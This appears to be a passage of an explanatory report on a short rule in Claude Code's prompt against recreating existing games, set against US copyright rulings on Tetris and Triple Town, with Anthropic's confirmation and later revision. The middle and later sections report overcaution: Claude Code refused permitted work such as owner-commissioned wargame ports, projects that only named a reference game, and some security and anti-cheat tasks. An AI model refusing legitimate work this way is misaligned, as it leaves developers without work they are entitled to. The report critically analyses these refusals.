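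The last item is "games from the user's own designs and assets". It covers people who arrive with a design document, drawings or music, such as Salge with the 2005 concept about the stranded alien. It less clearly covers a developer who designs a game but buys the art from an online shop, since "designs and assets" could mean that both must be the user's own. This is the only place where the text touches on ownership.

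The second sentence begins "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". The word "specific" limits the rule to individual games rather than genres. A game can exist before it is released, so the test build that Digital Sun was afraid to hand out would presumably count. Chess presumably would too, even though nobody owns it. A sensible model will still help a student program chess, but the reason for that exception has to come from outside the rule.

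The second sentence ends "even if it is renamed or called original". Without those words, a user could describe *Tetris* in full, ask for "an original game called Block Rain" and cite the first sentence, which tells the model to build original games. The clause makes the new title and the user's claim of originality irrelevant, so the model has to look at the game itself. A copy with new characters and a new setting is more than renamed, and the text doesn't settle whether it is still a recreation.

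The two sentences can also conflict. A studio that wants to rebuild its own ten-year-old game for a new console would be using its own designs and assets, which the first sentence allows, but it would also be recreating a specific existing game, which the second forbids. The text does not specify which sentence takes precedence.

The text also does not mention licences, expired copyright, private use or how close a copy has to be to break the rule. Osmani confirmed the rule in a post that Kicevski (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Adds a Claude Code Rule Against Recreating Existing Games*. He wrote of "someone else's specific game", but the rule does not include the words "someone else's".

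### What copyright covers in a game

Anthropic's stated reason for the rule was intellectual property, so copyright law is the obvious comparison. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Games* (2016) explains that copyright doesn't cover the idea for a game, its title or the way people play it, and that once a game is public, anyone may make another on similar principles. Copyright does cover the particular expression, such as the artwork, text and program code.

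A copyright owner who sues has to show that the defendant copied original expression without permission. Courts first set aside expression that copyright doesn't protect. If an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, those ways are unprotected, which lawyers call merger. Stock elements of a subject, called scènes à faire (scenes that a writer has to include), are also unprotected. One appeals court declined to stop a rival arcade golf game that had clubs, sand traps and a wind meter, because a realistic golf game needs them. This is close to the rule's "games in a genre".

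Two American cases from 2012 show where judges have drawn the line between a free idea and a protected game.

### *Tetris* and *Mino*

Desiree Golden, a recent college graduate, founded Xio Interactive to make a multiplayer game like *Tetris* for the iPhone. Xio asked Tetris Holding for a licence and didn't get one. Xio downloaded the official *Tetris* app, used it to develop its own version and released the result as *Mino* in May 2009. Tetris Holding had Apple take the game down in August. Xio contested the removal, and Tetris Holding sued in December.

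In *Tetris Holding, LLC v. Xio Interactive, Inc.*, Xio admitted copying *Tetris* on purpose but argued that it had researched the law and taken only rules and functions, which are free to copy. The federal judge, Freda Wolfson, agreed that the rules were free to copy. Anyone may make a game in which pieces made of squares fall down a board, the player turns them to fill rows, full rows vanish, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top.

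But Xio had taken much more than that. *Mino* had the same seven pieces in similar bright colours, and they moved and turned the same way. Its board was also 10 squares wide and 20 high, with the same preview of the next piece and the same shadow showing where the current one would land. Wolfson counted all of these as expression because a designer could have done each differently. Xio's own expert agreed that the pieces could be designed in almost unlimited ways. Nintendo had already used the rules of *Tetris* with a different look in *Dr. Mario*, where the player lines up coloured pills and viruses.

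Wolfson called the resemblance "akin to literal copying", even though Xio had not copied the source code or the exact images. If an AI agent recreates a game by writing every line of code afresh, it avoids one kind of copying, but the game can still infringe through what it shows on screen.

The judge ruled for Tetris Holding without a trial, on both copyright and trade dress (the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product). A court order followed in February 2013, as IPWatchdog reported in *Tetris Gets Permanent Injunction Against Xio* (2013).

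### *Triple Town* and *Yeti Town*

In *Triple Town*, the player places objects on a six-by-six grid. Three matching objects merge into something better, so three bushes make a tree, while wandering bears get in the way. Its maker, Spry Fox, asked 6waves, which had merged with Lolapps, for help in bringing the game to other platforms. Patent Arcade's *Bears Versus Yetis the Triple Town Copyright Infringement Case* reports that a confidentiality agreement of July 2011 gave 6waves access to the game's materials. That December, 6waves dropped the iPhone version of *Triple Town* and announced *Yeti Town*, a matching game of its own.

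*Yeti Town* replaced the meadow with snow and the bears with yetis. According to Game Developer, Spry Fox complained that the mechanics, tutorial wording, parts of the interface and in-game shop prices were all very similar to its own. 6waves asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that copyright did not cover what it had allegedly copied.

The court agreed about many of them. It said that anyone may make a game about matching objects to move up a hierarchy (reprinted in Patent Arcade's *Case Update*). It also thought the size of the grid was probably functional, since a much smaller one would make the game trivial. It still refused to dismiss the case. The court found the hierarchies similar, with *Triple Town* going from grass to bush to tree to hut and *Yeti Town* from sapling to tree to tent to cabin. It found the settings similar too, writing that "a snowfield is not so different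 from a meadow" (quoted in Juul 2012, *More protection for game design*).

This ruling is weaker than the one on *Tetris* because the court decided only that Spry Fox's complaint could go forward (Bloomberg Law, *Complaint Asserting Substantial Similarities Between Video Games Survives Dismissal Bid*, 2012). The companies settled in October 2012, and Spry Fox ended up owning the rights to both games. According to Patent Arcade, the companies' earlier business relationship probably influenced the court, so a developer without that relationship might have done better had it made *Yeti Town*.

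The two rulings are also hard to reconcile, because the dimensions of the board counted as expression in *Tetris* but probably as function in *Triple Town*. In *Recent Ruling in Triple Town/Yeti Town Game App Dispute Provides Cautionary Lessons*, Goldman concludes that clear guidance on how much of a game others may copy is unlikely to come soon, if ever.

### Six requests

The table shows how the rule and the law apply to requests a Claude Code user might make, if the rule is read literally and the user lives in the United States.

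| Request | Game rule | Copyright law | Rule compared with law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A falling-block puzzle | Allows it as a game in a genre | Allows it if the game has its own look | About the same |
| *Tetris* under another name | Forbids it | Forbids copying the look, allows the same rules with a new look | Same for a close copy, perhaps stricter for a redesign |
| A detailed description of a famous game that never names it | Forbids it if the result is a recreation | Depends on how much expression the result copies | Unclear |
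| A lost game rebuilt from screenshots | Probably forbids it | Probably forbids it without permission, unless fair use applies | Stricter in some cases |
| A port made with the owner's permission | Forbids it if a port is a recreation | Allows it | Stricter |
| A new maze game with the *Pac-Man* characters | Does not clearly forbid it | Forbids it without permission | Looser |

The request for a falling-block puzzle raises little difficulty, but the game the model builds could copy *Tetris*. *Tetris* dominates the genre so heavily that a model with no other guidance may well produce seven four-square pieces on a 10-by-20 board, which is roughly what got Xio into trouble. A careful user would ask for different shapes.

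The last clause of the rule seems to be meant for cases like *Tetris* under another name. A new name doesn't help in copyright law either. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Does Copyright Protect?*, copyright doesn't cover names, though a name can be a trademark, so renaming a copy may remove a trademark problem. In the *Triple Town* case, the new name counted slightly against the copyist, since the court thought 6waves might have chosen "Yeti Town" because it was copying. The law allows a version with the exact rules of *Tetris* and entirely new pictures, but a model could reasonably call that a recreation, so the rule may forbid it.

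Blake's *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who, without naming a game, asks for a top-down fantasy adventure with puzzles, a silent hero and a sword that gathers elemental powers. Blake considers this the core of a well-known copyrighted work. Perhaps it is, but a silent hero and a magic sword are ideas that anyone may use. The request becomes a legal problem when it also describes the map, the characters' appearance and the order of the dungeons, but the rule has no such threshold. The rule also depends on the model recognising the game, which is likely for a bestseller but much less likely for one a small studio released last month.

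A lost game is a harder case. Its copyright doesn't end when the last working copy is lost, and in the United States a company's copyright lasts 95 years from publication, so no commercial video game is old enough for its copyright to have expired. Screenshots also show the game's look, which Wolfson protected. Somebody who rebuilds the game for free could argue fair use, an exception for which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A free version of a game that nobody sells should do well on purpose and market but badly on amount. The rule doesn't allow for that argument. 3DM wrote on 2 November that the rule's effect on game preservation remained to be seen.

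Anthropic had itself promoted a project of roughly this kind. Anthropic's *Era Online* (2026) presents a talk from the company's developer conference about a 1999 online game that one person revived by using Claude Code to move it from Visual Basic 6 to modern software. The talk's summary doesn't mention who held the rights. If the developer owned the game, the first sentence of the rule would favour the project, but the second would still count against it.

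The rule and the law differ most plainly on the licensed port. Copyright infringement requires unauthorised copying, so a port made with the owner's permission doesn't infringe. The rule has no exception for permission, and the port isn't based on the user's own designs. Taken literally, the rule forbids the iPhone version of *Triple Town* that Spry Fox wanted from 6waves, because it would have been a faithful version of a specific existing game. A request for a matching game with yetis on a snowfield might pass as a game in a genre, even though that describes the game that led to the lawsuit.

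The *Pac-Man* request shows that the rule can also be too narrow. Wolfson describes an earlier case in which an appeals court treated the maze and the dots as stock elements but found that a rival game infringed by copying the characters. A new game that borrows famous characters isn't obviously a recreation of any one title, so the rule hardly applies to it. The same is true of many mods. The Usage Policy still applies to such requests, so a gap in the rule doesn't by itself permit them.

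### An instruction in the prompt and a filter

A company can also block requests with a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. When the filter finds a match, it stops the exchange regardless of what the model would have done. An instruction in the system prompt leaves the model's coding ability unchanged. The model reads the instruction along with the user's request and the project files, and decides whether it applies. Kicevski therefore calls the two sentences guidance, not a guarantee that Claude Code will block every request for a copy.

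For games, this approach has advantages over a keyword filter. A filter for the word "Tetris" would block a user who wanted a website listing *Tetris* tournaments, and it would miss a request for "the Russian game with the seven falling shapes". A model can usually distinguish these requests, and it can also detect that the project folder is full of another studio's artwork.

The model can judge a request only from the information available in its session. It can't see a contract, look up who owns a defunct studio or check that the user drew the pictures. It may also receive the project in pieces. A user who asks for falling shapes on Monday, a shadow piece on Tuesday and a 10-by-20 board on Wednesday never has to ask for *Tetris*, and in a new session the code already in the folder may be the model's only evidence of the earlier requests. Because the model judges each request afresh, two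 users who ask for the same thing may get different answers.

Anthropic had put copyright rules in prompts before. In September, Willison (2026) wrote about one in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. Lyrics are an easier subject for such a rule because their text is fixed, so a verse can be checked against the original.

### Whether two sentences are enough

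The best argument for a short rule is that the law has no precise one. Wolfson quotes an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who thought decisions about where an idea ends and its expression begins must "inevitably be ad hoc". If judges with months of evidence decide case by case, a page of detailed instructions is unlikely to give a model the right answer in seconds. People would also be more likely to search a long list for gaps. A model that can already recognize genres doesn't need a list of them, and Anthropic advised in July trusting the newest models with fewer instructions.

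That argument works for questions of degree, such as how similar a redesigned *Tetris* may be, but less well for ownership and permission. A court would ask about these first, and the answer is often yes or no. A short rule that leaves them out gives the wrong result for ordinary jobs, including licensed ports and a studio's work on its own older games. The subagent line in July had a similar fault.

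A model can't check whether a user has a licence, and anyone can claim to have one, so Anthropic could object to an exception for licensed work. But the model also can't check a user's claim that the designs and assets are their own, and under the first sentence of the rule it should accept that claim and build the game. With a few more words, Anthropic could have extended the same trust to people who work with the owner's permission, although this would let some liars through.

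## Anthropic's confirmation of 30 October and how it was reported

Anthropic confirmed the game rule in a short post on X by Addy Osmani on the morning of Friday 30 October, California time. Osmani also writes advice for the company's customers, including *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), which explained in September how to give the new model a whole task, steer a long run and check the result.

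### What Osmani wrote

In a post that Leong reproduces in full, Osmani confirmed that Anthropic had added two sentences to the prompt that Claude Code uses with Opus 5.5. They were meant to keep Claude from rebuilding "someone else's specific game". The only reason he gave was that using Claude to infringe intellectual property breaks Anthropic's Usage Policy. He said that original games, genre games and games built from the user's own designs and assets were "meant to keep working". Anthropic would keep adjusting the rule to get the balance right, he said, and he asked anyone whose own work Claude turned down in the meantime to "send it my way".

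"Meant to" expresses an intention, not a guarantee. The offer to look at refusals suggests that Osmani thought the rule might block some projects it shouldn't. A person can check who owns a game, which Claude can't, so the offer made sense for a small number of cases, but it would have worked less well for thousands. It also helped only developers who knew about it. Takahashi was writing for a games-business site whose readers might well have needed the offer, but ended the quotation just before it.

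The trade site Game Developer asked Anthropic about the rule for an article titled "Anthropic appears to have ordered AI tool Claude to stop remaking video games". According to Takahashi, a company spokesperson referred Game Developer to Osmani's post. The spokesperson apparently didn't correct or add to the post, so it is fair to treat it as Anthropic's position and not just one employee's account.

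### Friday's post and Monday's headlines

Osmani posted about ten hours after Chasm, so the confirmation dates from 30 October. Much of the press carried the story on Sunday 1 and Monday 2 November, which can make the confirmation seem two or three days later than it was. Takahashi's article appeared on Sunday and Leong's on Monday. Mercer (2026) listed Engadget and Yahoo Tech among the outlets that had covered the story in *Anthropic Adds Two Sentences to Claude Code to Block Game Clones*, also published on Monday. Mercer added that the sources gave neither the wording of the two sentences nor the reason for them, but both had been public since Friday.

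One report from the Sunday was more seriously out of date. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, wrote that Anthropic had not announced a change, although Osmani's post was by then nearly 45 hours old. Constantin cited the previous day's Tom's Hardware report for this, and also wrote that the Claude Code changelog did not mention a change.

Constantin was right about the changelog. "Not announced" is also defensible, if an announcement means a notice on the company's own site. But a reader would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not yet confirmed the rule. Constantin had read the developers' complaints on GitHub directly, so the article is more reliable on those than on Anthropic's response.

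### A confirmation without a changelog entry

Claude Code's changelog lists changes by release. If Anthropic sent the game rule from its servers, no release contained it and the changelog had no obvious place for it, so its absence there is not evidence against Osmani's post. The omission would be harder to excuse if the rule had shipped in a version of the program, as one reading of Öztürk's report allows.

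Anthropic's staff had used X for this kind of news before. In January, the company blocked outside programs that posed as Claude Code to use its subscriptions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that Thariq Shihipar, a member of technical staff who works on Claude Code, explained the block on X and acknowledged that the company's abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake and that Anthropic was restoring them. In April, Anthropic's Boris Cherny announced on X that people who ran Claude through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw would have to pay for that use separately from their flat-rate subscriptions, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026).

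These precedents make it less surprising that an employee spoke for the company on X, but X is still not a good place to record a change. A developer whose project stops working will probably check the changelog and the documentation. Few will search individual employees' posts, and at least one technology site covering the story seems to have missed this one. Adding an entry to the changelog or the documentation site would have taken Anthropic a few minutes.

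### "Someone else's specific game"

Osmani described a narrower rule than the one Chasm published. His version concerns "someone else's specific game", while the published text forbids a recreation of "a specific existing game", whoever owns it. The difference matters because Claude receives the rule and not Osmani's post. A user could paste Osmani's words into a prompt, but Claude could not check them, and under the rule it must already not be swayed by what a user calls a game.

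Osmani's wording does not prohibit a studio from rebuilding its own old game, although the rule's second sentence does. His offer to look at anything "that's yours" seems intended for such studios.

Paid work for a game's owner is a less clear case. A contractor who ports a client's game is recreating someone else's specific game, so Osmani's description covers the job even though the work infringes nothing. The contractor might also hesitate to send Osmani the refusal, because the game isn't the contractor's own. Adding "someone else's" to the rule would have helped owners, but Anthropic would have needed to mention permission to clearly help the people they hire.

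The post doesn't explain the difference. Osmani may have been paraphrasing, or describing what the rule was intended to do. Or Anthropic may have left ownership out on purpose, because Claude can't verify it, and planned to have a person correct any mistakes. In each case, the post is good evidence of what the company wanted but weaker evidence of what Claude Code would do.

### The Usage Policy's clause

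The policy that Osmani cited, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, is a set of terms for customers. It names Claude Code among the products it covers and, under a heading about illegal activity, forbids using them to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". It does not mention games, so a copied game falls under the same general clause as a pirated novel or a stolen logo.

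The phrase "a third party" fits Osmani's description better than it fits the rule. The policy bans only infringement, while the rule also covers legal recreations, such as a studio's remake of its own game.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), a notice of 8 October, introduced a new version of the policy that would take effect on 12 November. The older version, which had applied since 15 September 2025 according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), was still in force on 30 October, the day of Osmani's post. However, the policy page already showed the November text on 21 October, when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, saved a copy. Anyone who looked up the policy after reading Osmani's post was therefore probably reading terms that did not apply yet.

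This probably made no difference for intellectual property. Anthropic's notice describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. Its opening summary highlights influence operations, weapons, surveillance, high-risk advice, physical actions and abuse of the models, but not intellectual property. The older version very likely banned infringement in the same or similar words.

Two other passages in the November version bear on the game rule. In one, Anthropic says that its products include safeguards that may block some outputs, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the policy. If that applies to a refusal under the game rule, a refused developer has no reason to think that Anthropic has accused them of infringement. In the other, Anthropic forbids users from intentionally bypassing restrictions in its products without permission, for example by jailbreaking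 (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). A studio that tricked Claude Code into rebuilding the studio's own game might therefore break the policy without infringing anything, so writing to Osmani was the safer choice.

### What he left unconfirmed

Osmani did not quote the rule, but his post supports Chasm's text quite well. Both refer to two sentences, and both list original games, genre games and games made from the user's own designs and assets, in that order. He offered no support for several other claims that circulated with the text.

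| Claim | Osmani's post |
|---|---|
| Anthropic added two sentences about games to Claude Code's prompt | Confirmed |
| The sentences read as Chasm quoted them | Not quoted, but his description nearly matches |
| The flag tengu_heron_brook carried them | Not mentioned |
| They arrived around 27 October | Not mentioned |
| No setting turns them off | Not mentioned |
| Every Claude Code user has them | Not mentioned |
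| They apply to Opus 5.5 | Confirmed |
| They apply to other models or other Anthropic products | Not mentioned |

The share of users affected is the most important of these gaps. "On Opus 5.5" could mean every Claude Code session with that model, or only the sessions in a trial. VPNLab's installation lacked the text, but that fits either reading because nobody has reported which model it was using. Until the share is known, it is also hard to tell why Claude refuses one developer and not another, since it may have judged their projects differently or only one of them may have had the rule.

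The post is also consistent with the Claude apps having a similar rule. But Osmani's September guide covers the apps and Claude Code separately, so he probably named Claude Code because the change applied only to Claude Code, though this is only a reasonable guess based on how he writes.

Some reports filled these gaps with claims they attributed to Osmani. Blake's opening summary says Osmani confirmed that the restriction has already blocked legitimate work, including security research. Osmani confirmed neither. He wrote about what users should do "if" Claude refused a request, and he did not mention security. Blake later contradicts the summary by reporting that Anthropic has not confirmed any link between the game rule and refusals of reverse-engineering work. Blake also says someone first spotted the rule on 27 October, but that date is Chasm's estimate of when the rule was added.

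Leong prints the post but introduces it as a move against reverse engineering as well as cloning. A picture caption also describes "filters" within Opus 5.5, but Osmani mentioned only sentences in Claude Code's prompt, which don't affect other programs that use the model. GamesRadar+'s headline puts "prevent IP infringement" in quotation marks. The phrase fairly summarizes Osmani's reason, but it does not appear in his post.

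Takahashi erred on the side of caution. The headline says that Anthropic "may be" cracking down, above an article that quotes the company's confirmation.

### Theories about the motive

Osmani explained what Anthropic objected to, but not why it acted in October. The company had almost certainly banned infringement long before it told Claude Code to avoid recreating games. Commentators have offered several explanations for the timing, but Anthropic has confirmed none of them.

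Blake contrasts the game rule with a lawsuit over books. In June 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that training a model on copyrighted works was fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed copyright by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the library. Blake argues that the settlement dealt with the material that goes into Anthropic's models, while the game rule deals with what they produce.

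There is little evidence connecting the book case to the game rule. The case was about Anthropic's own copying, not anything its customers had made, and the rule came 13 months after the settlement. Anthropic's prompt against reproducing song lyrics, which Willison described in September 2026, is better evidence that the company was becoming more careful about copyright in Claude's output, but it doesn't show that the book case was the cause.

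Blake also calls the rule a direct response to pressure from the industry, but names no studio that had complained to Anthropic. The pressure Blake describes was on Valve, which developers had asked how it would keep AI-made clones from flooding Steam. Decomp.dev announced its closure and Digital Sun dropped its large playtest in the two weeks before the rule's estimated arrival, which fits Blake's claim, but Anthropic could have reacted to that news without anyone pressing it.

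Others suspected that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. Parreno suggested this in a subheading six hours before Osmani gave a reason, and Takahashi wrote that Anthropic may be trying to reduce its liability for copyright claims. This is the most plausible of the theories, because a publisher that finds a copy of its game with Claude in the credits might well consider suing Anthropic along with the user. It is also very close to Osmani's stated reason. A company that enforces its ban on infringement usually reduces its own legal risk too, so it is impossible to tell from the rule which motive mattered more.

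The restriction to Opus 5.5 suggests a simpler explanation. That model came out in September and was much better at building games than earlier ones, so a clause that had rarely mattered for games may have begun to matter within a few weeks. This would explain both the date and the choice of model. Bhutia comes close to this explanation by connecting the rule to the rise of fan-made recreations, but Osmani mentioned the model without saying why Anthropic had singled it out.

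## Refused projects and the change of early November

By the end of October, developers were complaining on Claude Code's public GitHub tracker that the tool had refused their game projects. The most detailed complaint is issue 106167, which the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC filed on 30 October, the day Osmani confirmed the game rule. Constantin described the thread two days later.

### A maker of digital wargames

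The developer builds personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. A board wargame simulates a battle or a campaign, usually with cardboard counters, a printed map and a long rulebook. A client who orders a digital version wants the same battle on the same map, so another game on the same theme is no use to them. The rule's second sentence, read literally, forbids every job of this kind.

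In the issue, the developer objected to "a blanket category rule against 'games'" that could not distinguish piracy from work commissioned by a game's owner. Calling the rule a blanket one overstates the text, which tells Claude to build original games. The objection about commissioned work is fair, because the rule mentions neither ownership nor permission.

### Refusals that began with a question

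The developer first wrote that around 27 October Claude Code had begun receiving a server-side instruction to refuse game work. Chasm estimated the same date, and the developer may have taken it from Chasm's post. According to a later update to the issue, Claude had kept doing the work after the rule reportedly arrived, and started refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected their projects.

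Most likely, the rule was in the prompt all along and Claude had not connected it with the work, because a request to fix how supply lines are calculated doesn't look like a request to recreate a game. The developer's question made Claude compare the whole project with the rule, and on a literal reading the project breaks it. That conclusion then stayed in the conversation and could influence the rest of the session.

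Anthropic can send a flag's text to different users at different times, so another possibility is that the rule reached this computer only shortly before the question. Or the developer may have pasted Chasm's text into the question, in which case Claude would have seen the rule even if Anthropic had never sent it. The saved settings file would have helped settle this, but Constantin doesn't mention anyone checking it.

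The case complicates the advice to ask Claude Code about its own instructions, because asking mid-project whether the rule applies may cause a refusal. It is safer to open a session in an empty folder and ask Claude only to quote any instructions about games.

### How a refusal could outlast its session

The refusals continued when the developer opened new sessions on the same code, even though a new session doesn't include the old conversation and Claude Code had done the work in earlier sessions without refusing.

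One commenter suggested that the refusal was now recorded in the project's memory or its Git history. Claude Code's memory consists of notes that it can save about a project and load in later sessions. Git, which most developers use to keep past versions of their code, stores a short message describing each saved change. If Claude had written in either place that the project broke a rule against reproducing games, it could read the remark in a new session and treat the matter as decided.

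The developer said they would try to clear the stored material. Constantin's article gives no result, so on 1 November the suggestion was plausible but untested. A simple test would be to copy only the source files into a new folder, without the notes or the Git history, and ask Claude for the same work there. If Claude did the work, the old notes probably caused the earlier refusal. If it refused again, the rule in the prompt would be the more likely cause. The developer would need to repeat the test several times, since Claude can answer the same request differently, and should keep the original folder because it holds the Git history, which records their work.

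If the commenter was right, changing the rule alone might not have fixed the project. Anthropic can replace the text it sends, but an old note on the developer's computer would stay until someone deleted it.

### Whose games they were

Another commenter in the thread was less sympathetic, and argued that unless the work was done for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port.

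That objection depends on what "own" means. A client might own the copyright in a wargame, as a publisher does, or only a boxed copy. "Personalised" versions sound more like a service for individual players, but the developer also wrote about commissioned work "for a game's owner", which could mean either. Constantin's account does not make clear which kind of ownership was meant.

If the clients are publishers, the objection fails and the refusals were plainly wrong. If they are players who own the game, the commenter has a point, since buying a game doesn't give the buyer the right to reproduce its map and rulebook. A player who makes a private digital version might have a reasonable fair use argument, but a business that charges for one would have a weaker argument.

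The comparison with reverse engineering is less convincing. A board game has no program to decompile, and its rules are printed for anyone to read. The developer writes new code to implement them, and American copyright law does not protect the rules. The legal risk comes from copying the map, the counters and the wording of the rulebook. A version with new artwork and rewritten text might not infringe any rights even without the publisher's permission, though it would still count as a recreation under the game rule.

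3DM also reported that people who wanted to digitise their own board games might be refused. The report gives no names or details and could easily be a secondhand account of the same issue, so it shouldn't count as a second case.

### The support bot and the appeal

The developer asked Anthropic's support service for help, and its bot replied that the policy covered all customers without exception. Support later passed both tickets to staff, and the developer also filed an appeal. Constantin reports no outcome for the tickets or the appeal.

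The bot's answer is true of the ban on infringement, which applies to everyone, but it doesn't address whether this project infringed anything. On the day the developer filed the issue, Osmani publicly offered to look at refusals of people's own work, but a customer who trusted the bot would have had no reason to expect that a person at Anthropic might reconsider.

The developer asked Anthropic to aim the rule at real copyright infringement and to give professionals a way to verify themselves.

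Anthropic already has a precedent for the second request. Its Usage Policy names verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, two fields in which legitimate professionals need help that other people could use to cause harm. Penetration testers, who are paid to break into companies' systems, ask many of the same questions as criminals, so checking who the customer is and what they do is a large part of deciding whether to help.

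Games would be harder to handle this way, because a professional can have permission for one game and not for the next. Verifying that Conflict Simulations LLC is a real business would show that its owner is a professional, but not that a client holds the rights to a particular wargame. Anthropic would have to check a contract for each game, which could take longer than building it.

The stakes are also lower, which is a reason to accept weaker proof. Mistaken help with a biological weapon could kill people, while a copied game mostly costs its owner money, and the owner can have it taken down or sue. Anthropic could ask users to declare, for each project, that they own the game or have permission, and keep the declaration in case of a dispute. American law already relies on something similar. When a website removes material after a copyright complaint, the person who posted it can respond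 with a statement made under penalty of perjury. Some users would lie, but their false declarations would be on record, and honest contractors could get back to work the same day.

### Refusals for naming a game

Other complaints came from people who had not asked for a copy. According to 凤凰网's *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), Claude Code might refuse a project merely because the user had mentioned an existing game as a reference for the new game's gameplay.

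Developers often describe a game by comparing it to an existing one, because a phrase such as "a farming game with the day cycle of *Stardew Valley*" can replace a long explanation. The published rule did not forbid such requests, since it allowed games in a genre and banned only recreations. Claude therefore misapplied the rule when it refused them, whereas the rule's literal wording does support the wargame refusals.

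This probably happened because a named game is the most visible sign of a request for a copy. The rule's last clause also told Claude not to believe a user who called a copy original. A developer who wrote "make an original game with combat like *Dark Souls*" had both named a game and called the result original, which looks suspicious to a model that has just read the rule.

It is hard to tell how common the refusals were. Tom's Hardware reported a wave of issues on the tracker, and Leong called legitimate developers "furious", but neither gives a rate. People whose projects went smoothly had no reason to file an issue.

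### Blocks on cybersecurity grounds

Some of the anger at the game rule was about another restriction. Constantin reports that Claude Code's cybersecurity safeguards had flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game, neither of which involved copying.

Both jobs resemble hacking. Anti-cheat software looks for programs that read or alter a game's memory, so its author has to know how such programs work and may write code that behaves like them. A security review lists weaknesses, which helps both the studio that wants to fix them and anyone who wants to exploit them. Safeguards against cyberattacks could block either job in a banking app as easily as in a game.

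The same safeguards may stop code that looks harmless. In *Someone using Claude Code with Zig getting blocked?*, a thread on a forum for the programming language Zig, a user reports that Claude Code refused to modify a simple program it had written in February, citing cybersecurity policies. The program's only connection with security was that it used certificates to check who was logging in, and Claude did not object to similar code in another project. This is one person's account, but the reason Claude gave had nothing to do with copying games.

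The two restrictions are easiest to confuse in reverse engineering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* mentioned both Anthropic's confirmation and users' reports of blocked reverse-engineering tasks in its headline. Someone who decompiles an old game could run into either restriction, since the work may lead to a recreation and uses the same tools as the search for security holes. Tom's Hardware had earlier acknowledged that the timing might be a coincidence, and nothing in these cases suggests it was more than that.

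The reason given for a refusal is the best clue to its source. In issue 106167, Claude cited an instruction against reproducing games, while the Zig user received a refusal on cybersecurity grounds. Loosening the game rule would not help a developer whose anti-cheat code had set off the cybersecurity safeguards.

### Osmani's second post

About four days after confirming the rule, Osmani announced a change to it on Tuesday 3 November, California time. 凤凰网 dates his post to 4 November, Beijing time, and published its own report at 2:04 that afternoon, when it was still 10:04 in the evening of 3 November in California. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* followed on 5 November, which can make the change seem two days more recent than it was.

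Osmani admitted that Claude Code had been "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". According to 凤凰网, he said the restriction had been too broad and that Anthropic had adjusted it for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code 2.1.317. He wanted Claude to help developers as much as possible with original work while protecting the intellectual property of people whose games already exist.

Under the adjusted rule, users may name an existing game to explain the gameplay or mechanics they want, and Claude should build an original game of that type. If a user explicitly asks for a copy, Claude should still refuse, but suggest an original game that offers a similar experience.

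| Request | Late October | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| An original game that uses a named game as a reference | Allowed by the wording, but Claude sometimes refused | Claude should build it |
| A copy of a named game | Forbidden | Still forbidden, but Claude should offer an original game instead |
| A studio's remake of its own game | Forbidden by the wording, though Osmani said he would look at refusals | No exception reported, but Osmani still invited reports of refusals |
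| A copy commissioned by the game's owner | Forbidden by the wording | No exception reported |

The headline about a loosened cloning ban is therefore a little misleading. Anthropic loosened its treatment of people who mention an existing game, but Claude should still refuse to clone one. The article's opening also exaggerates the earlier restriction. It describes a complete block across Anthropic's AI tools, but Osmani had confirmed only two sentences in one tool's prompt for one model.

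The first part of the change brings the rule closer to copyright law. A user can now say they want the rules of *Tetris* with a new look, and Claude should be more willing to help. The risk is that Claude will copy the original too closely, since *Yeti Town* also offered an experience similar to an existing game and its makers were sued.

The second part makes a refusal more useful to some people than to others. Someone who asks for *Breakout* because they want to hit bricks with a ball will probably be happy with an original brick-breaking game. A wargame developer's client will not, because they commissioned the work to play a game they already know. The change therefore seems to fix the refusals over a named reference but leave the best-documented complaint unresolved. Osmani still asked developers to report cases where Claude wrongly refused to work on their own games, though this would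 help an owner more clearly than a contractor.

凤凰网 describes the new behaviour but does not give the new wording of the rule, so it is unclear whether Anthropic kept the clause about games that are "renamed or called original", which may have caused some of the trouble. If Anthropic kept the clause unchanged and added permission to name other games, Claude would still have to decide when a reference becomes a request for a copy.

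### A version number for the change

Osmani tied the change to a release, which is surprising because the rule reportedly came from Anthropic's servers and could be changed without one. Perhaps part of the rule was in the program, as Öztürk's mention of version 2.1.314 suggested. The server may also send different text to different versions, or Osmani may have named the current release simply to date the change.

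If the new text is in version 2.1.317, users with older copies have to update before Claude stops objecting to named references. Those users would include anyone who opted out of Anthropic's prompt experiments using the method that also stops automatic updates.

The change came in a numbered release, so the changelog was an obvious place for Anthropic to record it, but the entries for 2.1.317 and later versions have not been checked for a mention of it. The Usage Policy that took effect on 12 November still had only its general ban on infringement.

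### After the revision

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, less than a week after Osmani's second post. Both of his posts were about Opus 5.5, and it has not been checked whether Claude Code gives Fable 5.2 the same rule. If the newer model is at least as good at building games, Anthropic would have the same reason to have a rule, but it might have written a different one or relied on the model's training. It has also not been checked whether wrongful refusals continued after the revision.

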